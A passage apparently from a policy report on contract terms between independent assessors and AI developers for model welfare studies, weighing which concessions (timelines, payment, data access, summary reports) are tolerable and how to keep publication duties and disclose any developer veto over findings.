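The time limits are the easiest to relax. A comment period of 45 days would do little harm if silence still counted as consent, and a first study could have a later publication date. The assessor could also accept payment in instalments, leave sensitive data on the developer's premises while keeping the right to consult it again, and let the developer link to the summary instead of printing it. If further concessions were needed, the assessor could offer a summary report instead of a detailed one. This would be a real loss because readers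 would have less evidence to check, but they would still learn the conclusion.

The assessor should give highest priority to the duty to publish its conclusions, including after early termination, and to the materiality statement. In a welfare study, it also needs the minimum description of training on self-reports. Without that description, it may be publishing a conclusion that the developer trained the model to produce.

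If a developer insists on a veto over publication, the assessor can ask that any use of it be disclosed. Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that developers cannot block publication, but they also describe an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings while still requiring disclosure of the study's purpose and dates. A welfare contract could add that the assessor may announce when the developer has used the clause, so that readers know a finished report exists and who blocked it. The clause should also let the assessor disclose whether the findings were concerning or reassuring.
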